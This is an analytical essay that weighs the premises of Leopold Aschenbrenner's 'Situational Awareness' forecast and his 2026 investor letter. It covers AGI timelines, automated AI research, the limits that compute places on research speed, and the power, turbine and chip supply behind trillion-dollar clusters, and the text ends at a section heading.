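# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" on overcoming industrial and robotics bottlenecks

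## What Aschenbrenner argues, and why the argument starts without robots

"Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead" is a series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He forecasts that AI will match human AI researchers by about 2027, then take over their work and improve until it far surpasses people at every kind of thinking. He expects a boom in robots and factories to follow. He grants that the physical world will cause some delay but puts it at a few years at most, despite the objection that chips, power stations and robots take years to build however clever the software. In November 2026 he restated his argument, with new dates, in a 167-page letter to the investors in his fund.

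Aschenbrenner graduated first in his class from Columbia University at 19 and worked at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before joining OpenAI, according to Cassidy (2026) in *基金神童折戟对人工智能泡沫意味着什么？*, the Chinese translation of a New Yorker article. OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak of sensitive information. By his own account, reported in heise's *Ex-OpenAI employee writes AI essay*, he had written a memo after a security incident, warning that foreign actors might steal the company's algorithms, and had shown it to some board members.

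He also makes money if people believe him. When the essays came out he was already starting an investment firm, which he discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Axios warned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that he was "not a disinterested party". The fund, which shares the essays' name, opened in November 2024 with just over $100 million, according to Faisal's *AI Is Now Building Itself* (2026), and has bought into companies that gain from an AI boom. In early 2025 it took a stake in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 puts the gain since then at about 14.8-fold in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, as Varun notes in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026). These ties don't make the argument wrong, but several of the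 most striking numbers in the 2026 letter come from inside Anthropic, and his fund gains when those numbers impress people.

### Counting in powers of ten

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. One OOM is a factor of ten, so 5 OOMs is a factor of 100,000, and half an OOM is the square root of ten, a little over 3. An algorithm that gets the same result from a tenth of the computation adds one OOM, just as a cluster with ten times the chips would.

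His trend lines are about 0.5 OOM a year from computing power and about 0.5 from algorithms. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), describes the 2027 forecast as a straight-line extrapolation of these two rates. Since the factors multiply, the OOMs add:

10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10

Effective compute therefore grows about tenfold a year, and 10,000-fold in four years. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second essay in *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expects somewhat more than this trend alone gives, about five orders of magnitude over the next four years. He equates that with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released four years apart. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler.

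Aschenbrenner also counts gains from what he calls unhobbling, which means removing an obvious limit on a model. A model that must answer at once, with no scratch paper and no internet, performs below what its training would allow. Tools, or time to reason step by step, make it more useful without a larger training run. Unhobbling is the hardest part of the forecast to graph, and much of the forecast depends on it, because it is supposed to turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

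Aschenbrenner uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) fairly narrowly, to mean AI that can do all the work an AI researcher or engineer does at a computer. It doesn't need to do physical tasks such as making coffee. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans across all cognitive work.

### The five premises

With those terms the argument comes down to five claims.

1. AGI arrives by about 2027, if effective compute stays on trend and unhobbling continues.
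2. AGI automates AI research. People do that research at computers, so automating it takes no robots and no laboratories.
3. Automated research produces superintelligence in about a year, or a few years at most. This is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research.
4. Companies and governments can find the money, power and chips for computing clusters that cost up to a trillion dollars.
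5. Superintelligence solves robotics, and an industrial explosion follows, in which AI and robots build more factories and more robots at a rapidly growing rate.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 form a chain that depends on premise 4, because the same stock of chips has to train the AGI, run the automated researchers (100 million human equivalents, by Aschenbrenner's estimate) and test their ideas. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an independent digest of the essays, reports his view that electricity will be harder to obtain than investment, but that the United States could still supply enough by using natural gas.

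If premise 1 fails, nothing after it happens on schedule, but if only premise 2 or 3 fails, AI still improves at the old rate. Aschenbrenner wants to compress a decade of algorithmic progress, or 5 OOMs at 0.5 a year, into one year. With growing computing power added, the ordinary trend would cover the same 5 OOMs in about five years, and he says himself that superintelligence at that pace would be "wild enough". So a critic who shows that the intelligence explosion is slow has delayed premise 5 by some years but has not refuted it.

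### Why robots come last

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that AI has to do only one job at first, AI research. He is answering an objection he raises himself, that a machine with the mind of a PhD still could not fix a pipe or run a biology laboratory, so AI cannot transform much until somebody solves those problems. An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of an idea, writes code to test it, looks at the result and starts again, all on a computer. Aschenbrenner adds that some of the field's biggest advances were very simple. Residual connections, which made much deeper networks trainable, amount to adding a layer's input back to its output.

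Robotics therefore comes last in the argument, as something the automated researchers produce. Premises 1 to 3 do not require a working robot, so evidence that robots are clumsy in 2024 or 2026 does not count against those premises. It counts only against the speed claimed in premise 5. Aschenbrenner replies that robots mainly lack good learning algorithms, which millions of automated researchers would be well placed to find.

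Economists raise a more general form of the objection. When a society automates 80% of its tasks, the other 20% become the bottleneck, and growth stays modest. Aschenbrenner accepts the model but denies that it applies, because he is talking about automating one small occupation, not the whole economy. Other work, such as cutting hair, may stay unchanged throughout. This seems right, but the same logic applies within the occupation, as he concedes. The last tenth of a researcher's job may be the hardest to automate, and human researchers will remain the bottleneck until AI can do it.

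He sketches a slower path for that case. In 2026/27, systems that nearly replace an engineer speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times. In 2027/28, systems that automate more than 90% of research speed it up by at least 3 times. In 2028/29, the speedup reaches 10 times and superintelligence arrives.

The argument starts without robots, but its early premises still depend on industry. Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, and until premise 5 comes true, people have to make those chips in factories and connect them to power plants.

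### Is AGI by 2027 plausible?

The rest of the argument depends on premise 1, which Axios reported was a minority view even within the industry in 2024. Trent Kannegieter (2024) made one of the more detailed cases against it that August in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in the online journal Lawfare. He argued that the forecast depended on solving several open problems at once and that a decade's delay was easy to imagine, though he did not claim that AGI was impossible. He cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by around 2060.

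He first criticized the comparison of language models to a high-schooler. The models of the time could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can, but some had invented court cases for a legal brief or recommended glue to thicken pizza sauce. He argued that placing human and machine ability on one axis hides the weaknesses that will still matter after more scaling.

The second was reasoning. Kannegieter held that language models match patterns without learning the rules behind them, and he cited test results. A model trained on "A is B" could not readily infer that B is A. GPT-4's accuracy at arithmetic never passed 10% once the numbers reached five digits. On the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that deliberately avoids language, the best model scored 43% against a human average of 84%. A system that cannot reason beyond its training data cannot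 do AI research, which consists largely of new situations.

The next objections concerned data and reliability. Analysts expected high-quality public text to run out around 2028, and much of what experts know isn't written down. A model that fabricates even occasionally would build later research on its earlier fabrications. Kannegieter found the word "hallucination" only once in 165 pages. He also thought the argument about unhobbling assumed an ability that models lacked, since a model with internet access still has to judge which pages to trust.

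The objection about reasoning has held up worst. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures that were still open, so they could not have copied the proofs from training data. A computer checked the proofs line by line, which rules out steps that merely sound right. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. A shortage of data has not stopped progress either. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. Those models work through a problem at length before answering, which is close to what Aschenbrenner meant by unhobbling.

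Kannegieter's complaint about the single axis has held up better. A system that can prove a theorem mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but still cannot replace a research team, does not fit anywhere on a line from preschooler to professor. Aschenbrenner expected this unevenness, writing that AI would be far beyond human level at coding by the time it matched humans at its weakest skill. Still, the unevenness makes success in mathematics a poor guide to when premise 1 will come true. Answers in mathematics and software are quick and easy to check, but much of research lacks such checks, and the worry about reliability still applies to judgments such as which experiment deserves a month of computing time.

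AI already does a large share of the work inside the laboratories. Anthropic's agents work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, according to the 2026 letter as reported by 晓静 (2026) in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. At OpenAI's research organisation, the ratio is about eight agent workdays to one human workday, up from 0.7 in May 2025. These figures measure how much work people hand over, not how much of it was worth doing or whether the agents could go on without direction. AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense requires that they can, and by that standard it has not arrived. The forecast has a year left to run and looks far more reasonable now than it did to most readers in 2024.

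### The letter of November 2026

Aschenbrenner dated the letter 24 November, and The Wall Street Journal reported on it the next day. A stock analyst later posted the full text online, as Truman Dickerson wrote in Business Insider. Dina (2026) gives this sequence in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The Journal reported that the fund had lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. Cassidy describes how semiconductor shares fell in July, the banks that had lent to the fund demanded cash, and the fund had to sell most of its shares to the hedge fund Citadel at a discount. This is a serious mark against Aschenbrenner's handling of borrowed money, but it is weak evidence about AI, since a fund with enough debt can fail in one bad month even when its forecast for the decade is correct.

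The forecast became bolder. Aschenbrenner expects about three years' worth of progress in 2027, within a modelled range of two to six. According to 凤凰网, he predicts that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% of it by that November. 凤凰网 also reports that he expects automated researchers better than any human by the end of that year and full superintelligence in 2028. Accounts differ on how firmly he holds the 2028 date. Dina reports that he told investors superintelligence "will arrive" then, while Faisal reports that he called this plausible and stressed that the timing is highly uncertain.

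These dates match the faster of the two paths in his 2024 essays, but his estimate of current progress fits the slower one. He now puts overall AI progress at 1.5 to 2 times its old pace, which he had tentatively forecast for the near-engineers of 2026/27. The order of events has not changed. 晓静 describes two phases in the letter, an acceleration of algorithms that has already begun and a physical acceleration from 2028, when AI helps design chips and robots help build data centres.

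Reactions differed more over timing than direction. Elon Musk first joked that the fund should rename itself for its lack of situational awareness. Hours later he agreed that superintelligence and robots would far exceed everything humans do, but added that an investor's timing matters enormously on such a volatile curve. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treated the letter as a summary of how far the views of Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged. Aschenbrenner quantifies that gap by estimating that share prices imply only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year's AI progress in 2027.

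The sharper criticism, from 虎嗅网, is that much of the data comes from the companies themselves and that the letter extends straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Aschenbrenner partly agrees about the most important line. 凤凰网 reports that he acknowledges assuming the curve behind the 50% and 95% figures for Claude rather than fitting it to data. Those two percentages are his schedule for premise 1, and the first is due in June 2027.

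## Can millions of automated researchers get past limited compute?

Premises 2 and 3 depend on how many automated researchers the available chips could run and how much faster AI would improve as a result. The number of chips limits that speedup because AI research advances largely through experiments, which also require chips.

### The count of 100 million

In a footnote to *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calculates the number of automated researchers. He converts the number of chips into a number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process and produce, and then converts that into an equivalent number of people.

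1. By 2027 AI companies have tens of millions of chips, measured in units of Nvidia's older A100, at about $1 an hour each.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, cost about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens.
3. Thirty million chips therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
4. A person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. A trillion divided by 6,000 is 167 million, which he rounds up to 200 million human equivalents.
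5. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.

The estimate of 100 million automated researchers roughly matches the available compute. Thinking at 100 tokens a minute, 24 hours a day, they would produce about 14 trillion tokens a day, and half the GPU fleet could supply 12 trillion.

The inputs are less certain. The figure of 100 tokens a minute is a guess based on people's internal monologue. Aschenbrenner also assumes that a token from the best model will cost about the same in 2027 as in 2024, because GPT-4 had become cheaper than GPT-3 was at its release. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as a person to solve the same problem, the estimate falls from 100 million researchers to 10 million. But even a hundredfold error would leave a million, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory in 2024, so a large error here would not defeat the argument. The assumption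 about sharing computing power looks more doubtful, because paying customers use chips that researchers would like to have. Anthropic used about 15% of its computing power for its own work with Claude in September 2026, according to the 2026 letter as reported by 晓静.

Aschenbrenner also proposes running fewer researchers at higher speed. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that a company can give up k³ parallel copies of a model to get one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, the company gives up 125 copies for one that is 25 times as fast. If the copies start at 5 times human speed, the faster one runs at 125 times human speed. Aschenbrenner concludes that the fleet could run about a million researchers at roughly 100 times human speed.

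This seems to count the initial speed twice. A hundred million human equivalents at 5 times human speed are 20 million copies, and dividing those by 125 leaves 160,000. The trade reduces the total thinking by four-fifths, which is hard to see from his round numbers. It may still be worth making, because some problems have to be solved in sequence.

### Waiting for the experiments to finish

Aschenbrenner lists five bottlenecks and calls experiment compute the most important. A new training method may seem promising in theory and fail in practice, so researchers have to test it by training a model. A million times more researchers would have no more chips for this than the human researchers had, and might spend their time waiting for results. Aschenbrenner accepts that research will not go a million times faster, but claims that automated researchers could get ten times as much out of the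 same chips.

Aschenbrenner gives several reasons to think automated researchers could get past limited compute. Researchers usually test an idea on a small model and extrapolate, and the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took eight chips and a few days to train. He expects that by the time of AGI, a model the size of GPT-4 will count as small, and a laboratory's training cluster could run 100,000 experiments of that size in a year. A method that halves the compute needed for training would also double the number of experiments they could run. And automated researchers would waste fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and running only the informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. An intern told him that a supervisor kept rejecting proposed experiments because the supervisor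 could already predict the results. A model trained on the outcomes of millions of experiments might predict results even better.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the estimate of 3 to 10 comes from informal conversations. The full training run is also a constraint because it takes months. Aschenbrenner suggests doing only one or two such runs during the intelligence explosion, or giving up one of the 5 OOMs to finish a run in days.

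Aschenbrenner finds a counterargument from his friend James Bradbury the most compelling. Academic machine learning has tens of thousands of researchers, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies make most of the progress at the frontier. If progress depended mainly on research labour, the academics should contribute far more. Bradbury argues that they don't because they lack compute.

Aschenbrenner replies that there are only thousands of strong academics, that until recently most of them did not work on language models, and that those who did lacked the companies' unpublished knowledge. He adds that academics can't copy themselves or think at 100 times human speed, and that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI without pulling far ahead. The points about academics weaken Bradbury's example, because academics lack knowledge as well as chips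 and nobody can tell from their case which shortage matters more. But they don't show that labour can replace chips. The DeepMind rumour, if true, suggests only that chips are not enough without the right people.

### How far labour can replace chips

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function:

Y = [aL^r + (1−a)K^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the rate of research progress, L is research labour, K is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−r), so a lower r means labour is a poorer substitute for compute.

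Suppose L, K and Y all start at 1, and K stays there while L grows without limit. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero and Y approaches (1−a)^(1/r). Progress then has a ceiling, however many researchers there are. With a = 0.5 the formula gives these speedups:

| r | Elasticity | With a million times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4.0x | 4x |
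| −0.3 | 0.77 | 9.6x | 10x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 24x | 32x |

Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup therefore requires an elasticity of about 0.77 or more. At 0.5, a hundred million researchers would only double the pace, and another hundred million would add almost nothing. Because extra researchers hardly matter near the ceiling, his argument depends on this elasticity rather than the number of researchers in the footnote.

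Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in 2025, using data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If chips can easily replace people, a company should buy many more chips per researcher as chips become cheaper relative to wages. In their first specification, which counts raw compute, the companies did so, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. At that value, limited compute puts no ceiling on what additional researchers can achieve. The second specification counts how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest current models. Those experiments grew more expensive as the models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A true elasticity can't be negative, so this is effectively zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra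 experiments.

The two results bracket every value anyone has argued for. Ten years of data from four companies can't settle the matter, but the results suggest that it depends on how large experiments have to be. If small experiments are a reliable guide to large models, the first specification is closer to the truth and Aschenbrenner is probably right, but if ideas have to be tested near full size, he is wrong.

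Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in the same year that limited compute would not stop an intelligence explosion early on. Economists' usual low estimates of the elasticity come from ordinary industries, where the ratio of workers to machines varies modestly, and he doubts they extrapolate to a millionfold increase in labour. He also pointed out that algorithms kept improving even though training runs had grown so fast that companies could run few full-size experiments. That is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence for 0.77, because the companies' total compute was growing throughout.

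### The last tasks and the limits of algorithms

Another bottleneck is the set of tasks that AI can't yet do, which people will have to keep doing at human speed. If AI does 90% of a researcher's work instantly and the remaining 10% takes as long as before, the whole job goes at most ten times faster. If AI does only 50%, the job goes at most twice as fast. Aschenbrenner expects only a threefold speedup at the stage where AI automates over 90% of research, so he has left a wide margin for people and machines slowing each other down. He thinks this bottleneck will cause a delay of a couple of years.

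The other objection is that algorithms may have little room left to improve. There is certainly a limit, since 25 more OOMs would mean training GPT-4 with fewer than ten arithmetic operations, but Aschenbrenner needs only 5. He notes that Meta's Llama 3 used as much computation to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a hard question, and that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need. Both suggest that there is still a lot of waste to remove. This is the objection he answers most convincingly, although the amount of room left doesn't determine how long the improvements take to find.

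### When ideas get harder to find

The remaining two objections both start from the fact that researchers find the easy ideas first. One is that automated researchers will only keep progress going at its present rate. Aschenbrenner answers that this would be a strange coincidence, because a laboratory might need thousands of researchers in four years' time to stay on trend, and it would have 100 million.

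The second is that progress will surge and then fizzle out. By Aschenbrenner's rough calculation, algorithms that improve by half an order of magnitude a year become 100 times more efficient in four years. Over such a period, a leading laboratory's research staff grew perhaps tenfold, from tens of people to hundreds, so ten times the effort produced a 100-fold gain. If that gain then lets a company run 100 times more automated researchers, it has far more than the tenfold increase it needs for the next 100-fold gain, and progress can sustain itself.

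The calculation attributes all the progress to researchers, but their compute also grew. On his trend of 0.5 OOM a year, it grew 100-fold over the same four years. If labour and compute have equal weight, combined research input grew about 32-fold (the square root of 10 × 100) and produced the 100-fold gain. With compute fixed, 100 times more researchers would raise combined input only tenfold and produce about a 22-fold gain. Each later round would yield less, and the explosion would fade. On these figures, labour needs more than two-thirds of the weight for the process to sustain itself. Treating more efficient algorithms as extra experiment compute doesn't change that threshold, provided one counts both past and future gains this way.

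As a fallback, Aschenbrenner argues that even a surge that fades could first cover several OOMs, because the initial jump in labour is so large. He compares it to a country raising its spending on science from 1% to 20% of national income, which would speed up growth for decades, though not forever. This argument works if labour can replace chips fairly well, but if the elasticity of substitution between them is low, the ceiling in the table limits the surge as well.

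### Can research run ahead of the economy?

The researcher Ege Erdil argues that AI research cannot accelerate on its own while the rest of the world stays the same. In his view, research depends as much on compute and experience from real use as on thinking, and the first two grow with the wider economy. He thinks an AI that could replace researchers completely would also have most of the skills needed to replace other workers, so he expects automation to spread broadly, with research as one part of it. He also expects full automation to take longer than Aschenbrenner predicts.

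Erdil and Aschenbrenner agree that AI will eventually do nearly all work, but they disagree about whether more cognitive work can make up for a shortage of other inputs, such as compute. Progress since 2024 gives Erdil's opponents some support, because AI took over much of the coding in AI labs well before it changed most other occupations. But coding is only part of research, and the measured gains in overall research speed are much smaller.

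### Measured speed in 2026

On the slower path that Aschenbrenner sketched in 2024, AI should by now be speeding up the work by 1.5 to 2 times. The best test comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

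METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

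The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because it got the same benefit from the same technique. This explanation fits the public record well, including the fact that the industry's frontier has not doubled in speed twice. METR saw private data that might rule it out, but that data is redacted for everyone else. A further acceleration at Anthropic in 2027 would be hard to explain this way.

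OpenAI's figures look more impressive. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain analysed the 13 models in that record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

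This does not show that research is going seven times faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the measure covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the broader capability indices show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

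The break may also have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this first stage of training. One of its executives described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, people did most of the research, and OpenAI then released the backlog together. If gw is right, the steep decline should flatten in 2027 because the backlog will have run out.

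### Fifty times the code, twice the experiments

The 2026 letter puts algorithmic progress at 2 to 3 times its old pace. 晓静 reports that Aschenbrenner derived this figure from METR's estimate, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's result. In his accounting, hardware still adds 0.5 OOM a year, while algorithms would now add 1 to 1.5 instead of 0.5. The total rises from 1 OOM a year to between 1.5 and 2, which matches the 1.5 to 2 times speedup he gives for AI progress overall.

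The letter also concedes that researchers who write 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments still need scarce chips and some of the work needs human judgment. Thomas Kwa has modelled why a large increase in code may mean only a small increase in research. If half of a researcher's work was not coding, and each piece of code needed its full share of that other work, code output could never more than double. A much larger increase means that people now write code they once would have thought not worth the effort. Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute his assumptions, but the letter's figures also suggest that research grows much less than code output.

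They also allow a rough check on Aschenbrenner's central claim from 2024, which requires ten times as much progress from the same chips. If algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast with twice as many experiments, each experiment yields between 1 and 1.5 times as much progress as before. The comparison is somewhat unfair to him, because today's agents are not the full researchers he had in mind and some of the extra experiments may come from using chips better. Still, most of the gain he predicted has yet to appear.

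His forecast for 2027 requires much of this speedup to appear soon. It packs three years of progress into one, which means 3 OOMs. If hardware supplies its usual 0.5, algorithms must supply the other 2.5, five times their old pace on average over the year. In the production function above, with equal weights and no additional experiment compute, a fivefold speedup is possible only if the elasticity is at least 0.7.

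## Can the power, chips and money for a trillion-dollar cluster be found?

Premise 4 is that companies and governments can keep adding computing power at the trend rate, even when a single cluster of chips costs up to a trillion dollars. This premise matters more if extra researchers can't make up for scarce chips, because faster progress then depends on building more chips. Aschenbrenner argues for it in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another of the 2024 essays.

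Aschenbrenner starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and projects growth of half an order of magnitude (OOM), or about threefold, a year. He measures cluster size in H100-equivalents, each of which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Year | Largest training cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
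| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

For the 2030 row, Aschenbrenner assumes that each H100-equivalent draws 1 kW, including cooling and networking, so 100 million of them draw 100 GW. Running continuously for a year, they would use 876 TWh, about a fifth of the 4,250 TWh that the United States generates annually.

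Aschenbrenner takes a price of $25,000 per H100 and assumes that chips make up half the cost of a cluster. At $50,000 per H100, a cluster of 100 million would cost $5 trillion. He also assumes that a dollar buys 35% more computing each year, or about 6 times more after six years (1.35^6), which cuts the cost to $0.8 trillion. The 35% looks generous, because he notes that the best chips improved less than tenfold on this measure in the previous decade, which is under 26% a year. At 26%, the cluster would cost about $1.25 trillion, still close to the figure in his table.

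A second table covers all AI investment worldwide, including the chips that serve customers. Here he assumes that spending doubles every year. The last column compares demand with the 2024 capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

| Year | AI investment | H100-equivalents shipped | Power, as share of US generation | Share of TSMC's advanced production |
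|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

Aschenbrenner expects a cluster costing about $100 billion or less to be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster, in the bottom row of both tables, is for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turns out harder than he expects. The rows for 2026 and 2028 therefore matter most to his argument.

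### Gas and turbines

Aschenbrenner called power probably the biggest constraint on supply. American generation had grown by barely 5% in ten years, and a large nuclear plant takes a decade to build. He proposed using natural gas instead. The Marcellus and Utica shale around Pennsylvania produced 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate about 150 GW with simple generators or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also use the exhaust heat. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need 1,200 new wells, which forty rigs could finish in ten months if each drilled three wells a month.

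Aschenbrenner's gas figures don't quite fit together. At 0.01 billion cubic feet a day per well, 1,200 wells yield 12 billion, but by his conversion 100 GW takes 14 billion with combined-cycle plants and 24 billion with simple generators. That means 1,440 to 2,400 wells, or 12 to 20 months of drilling. He also says one rig could then replace the depleted wells, but his figures imply at least six. There is still enough gas, and neither error matters much, since the region had 80 rigs at work in 2019.

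The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objected in 2024 that Aschenbrenner underestimated how long it would take to supply the energy and data for much larger models. Data has not held progress back, but she has a better case on energy, because gas plants need turbines. Aschenbrenner conceded that the turbines were the harder part, but thought 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion and that a combined-cycle plant would take about two years to build. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an essay that scores his forecasts, reports that waits for the largest turbines have since reached six years and that manufacturers had sold all their production through 2027.

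The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, explain the delay in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025). At normal profit margins, a new factory for turbines, transformers or switchgear pays off only if demand lasts for decades. Turbine makers expanded for a boom in the early 2000s and nearly went bankrupt when it collapsed. The three largest expected to sell about 100 GW of turbines over the next five years, so one trillion-dollar cluster would need everything they sell in that time.

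But Patel and Dean also think that buyers can pay suppliers to hurry. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so paying twice as much for 100 GW of turbines would add about 7% to the total bill. The extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of the manufacturers' capital spending, which should be enough to persuade them to expand. New factories would still take time to build, though, and the 2030 row leaves little time for that.

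Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas plants that developers plan to build for their own data centres because waiting for the grid takes too long. This is far more than the big three expected to supply in five years, so much of it will either be late or use other equipment. One alternative is the fuel cell, which turns gas into electricity without a turbine.

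Aschenbrenner blamed the remaining barriers on permitting rules and climate pledges. The pledges have proved weak. Meta, for example, ordered ten gas plants for a single data centre in Louisiana. He paid less attention to local opposition. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. The site lists eight projects that opponents have contested, blocked or stopped, compared with 96 large ones running or under construction, so opposition has not slowed the build-out much yet.

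Construction workers could also run short. Over 5,000 people worked on building the 1.2 GW site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 GW would take about 417,000 people. The United States has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers.

### A national project

Aschenbrenner's tables assume that private companies build the clusters. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) asked what the American government could do if it combined the companies' chips and spent as large a share of national income as it did on the Apollo programme. They estimated that by the end of 2027 such a project could have 27 million H100-equivalents and train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. A training run that large would be two years ahead of the trend.

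The project would need only 7.4 GW, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Developers already planned 8.8 GW of new gas generation for 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority. Berg and Ho concluded that chips would limit the project before power did.

This is a good argument against the claim that the 2028 row is physically impossible, although it leaves out politics and the months of smaller test runs that come before a very large one. It supports Aschenbrenner's forecast less well, because no such project exists and separate companies are bidding against each other for the same turbines and chips.

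### Chips and memory

Aschenbrenner expected chips to be a smaller problem than power. A silicon wafer yields about 35 H100s, so the 100 million in a trillion-dollar cluster would take about 2.9 million wafers. That is nearly all of the roughly 3 million that TSMC's two most advanced production lines could make in a year. A new factory costs about $20 billion and could supply some 42 million H100-equivalents a year. He thought dozens might be needed, and that the total cost could exceed $1 trillion with memory and other equipment included.

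Money is not the obstacle to expanding TSMC either. Patel and Dean calculated that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have paid for TSMC's last three years of capital spending. Aschenbrenner worried more that TSMC would not try to expand quickly enough, because it did not believe demand would grow so fast. He projected that AI would use four times TSMC's 2024 capacity by 2030. If the rest of its business stays the same size, TSMC must grow fivefold in six years. That means doubling about every two and a half years, compared with five years for its previous doubling.

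Aschenbrenner expected two other bottlenecks to limit growth sooner: high-bandwidth memory, which keeps a chip supplied with data, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the chip. Other industries use little of either, so AI had less existing capacity to take over. He called both comparatively easy to expand.

### Who pays?

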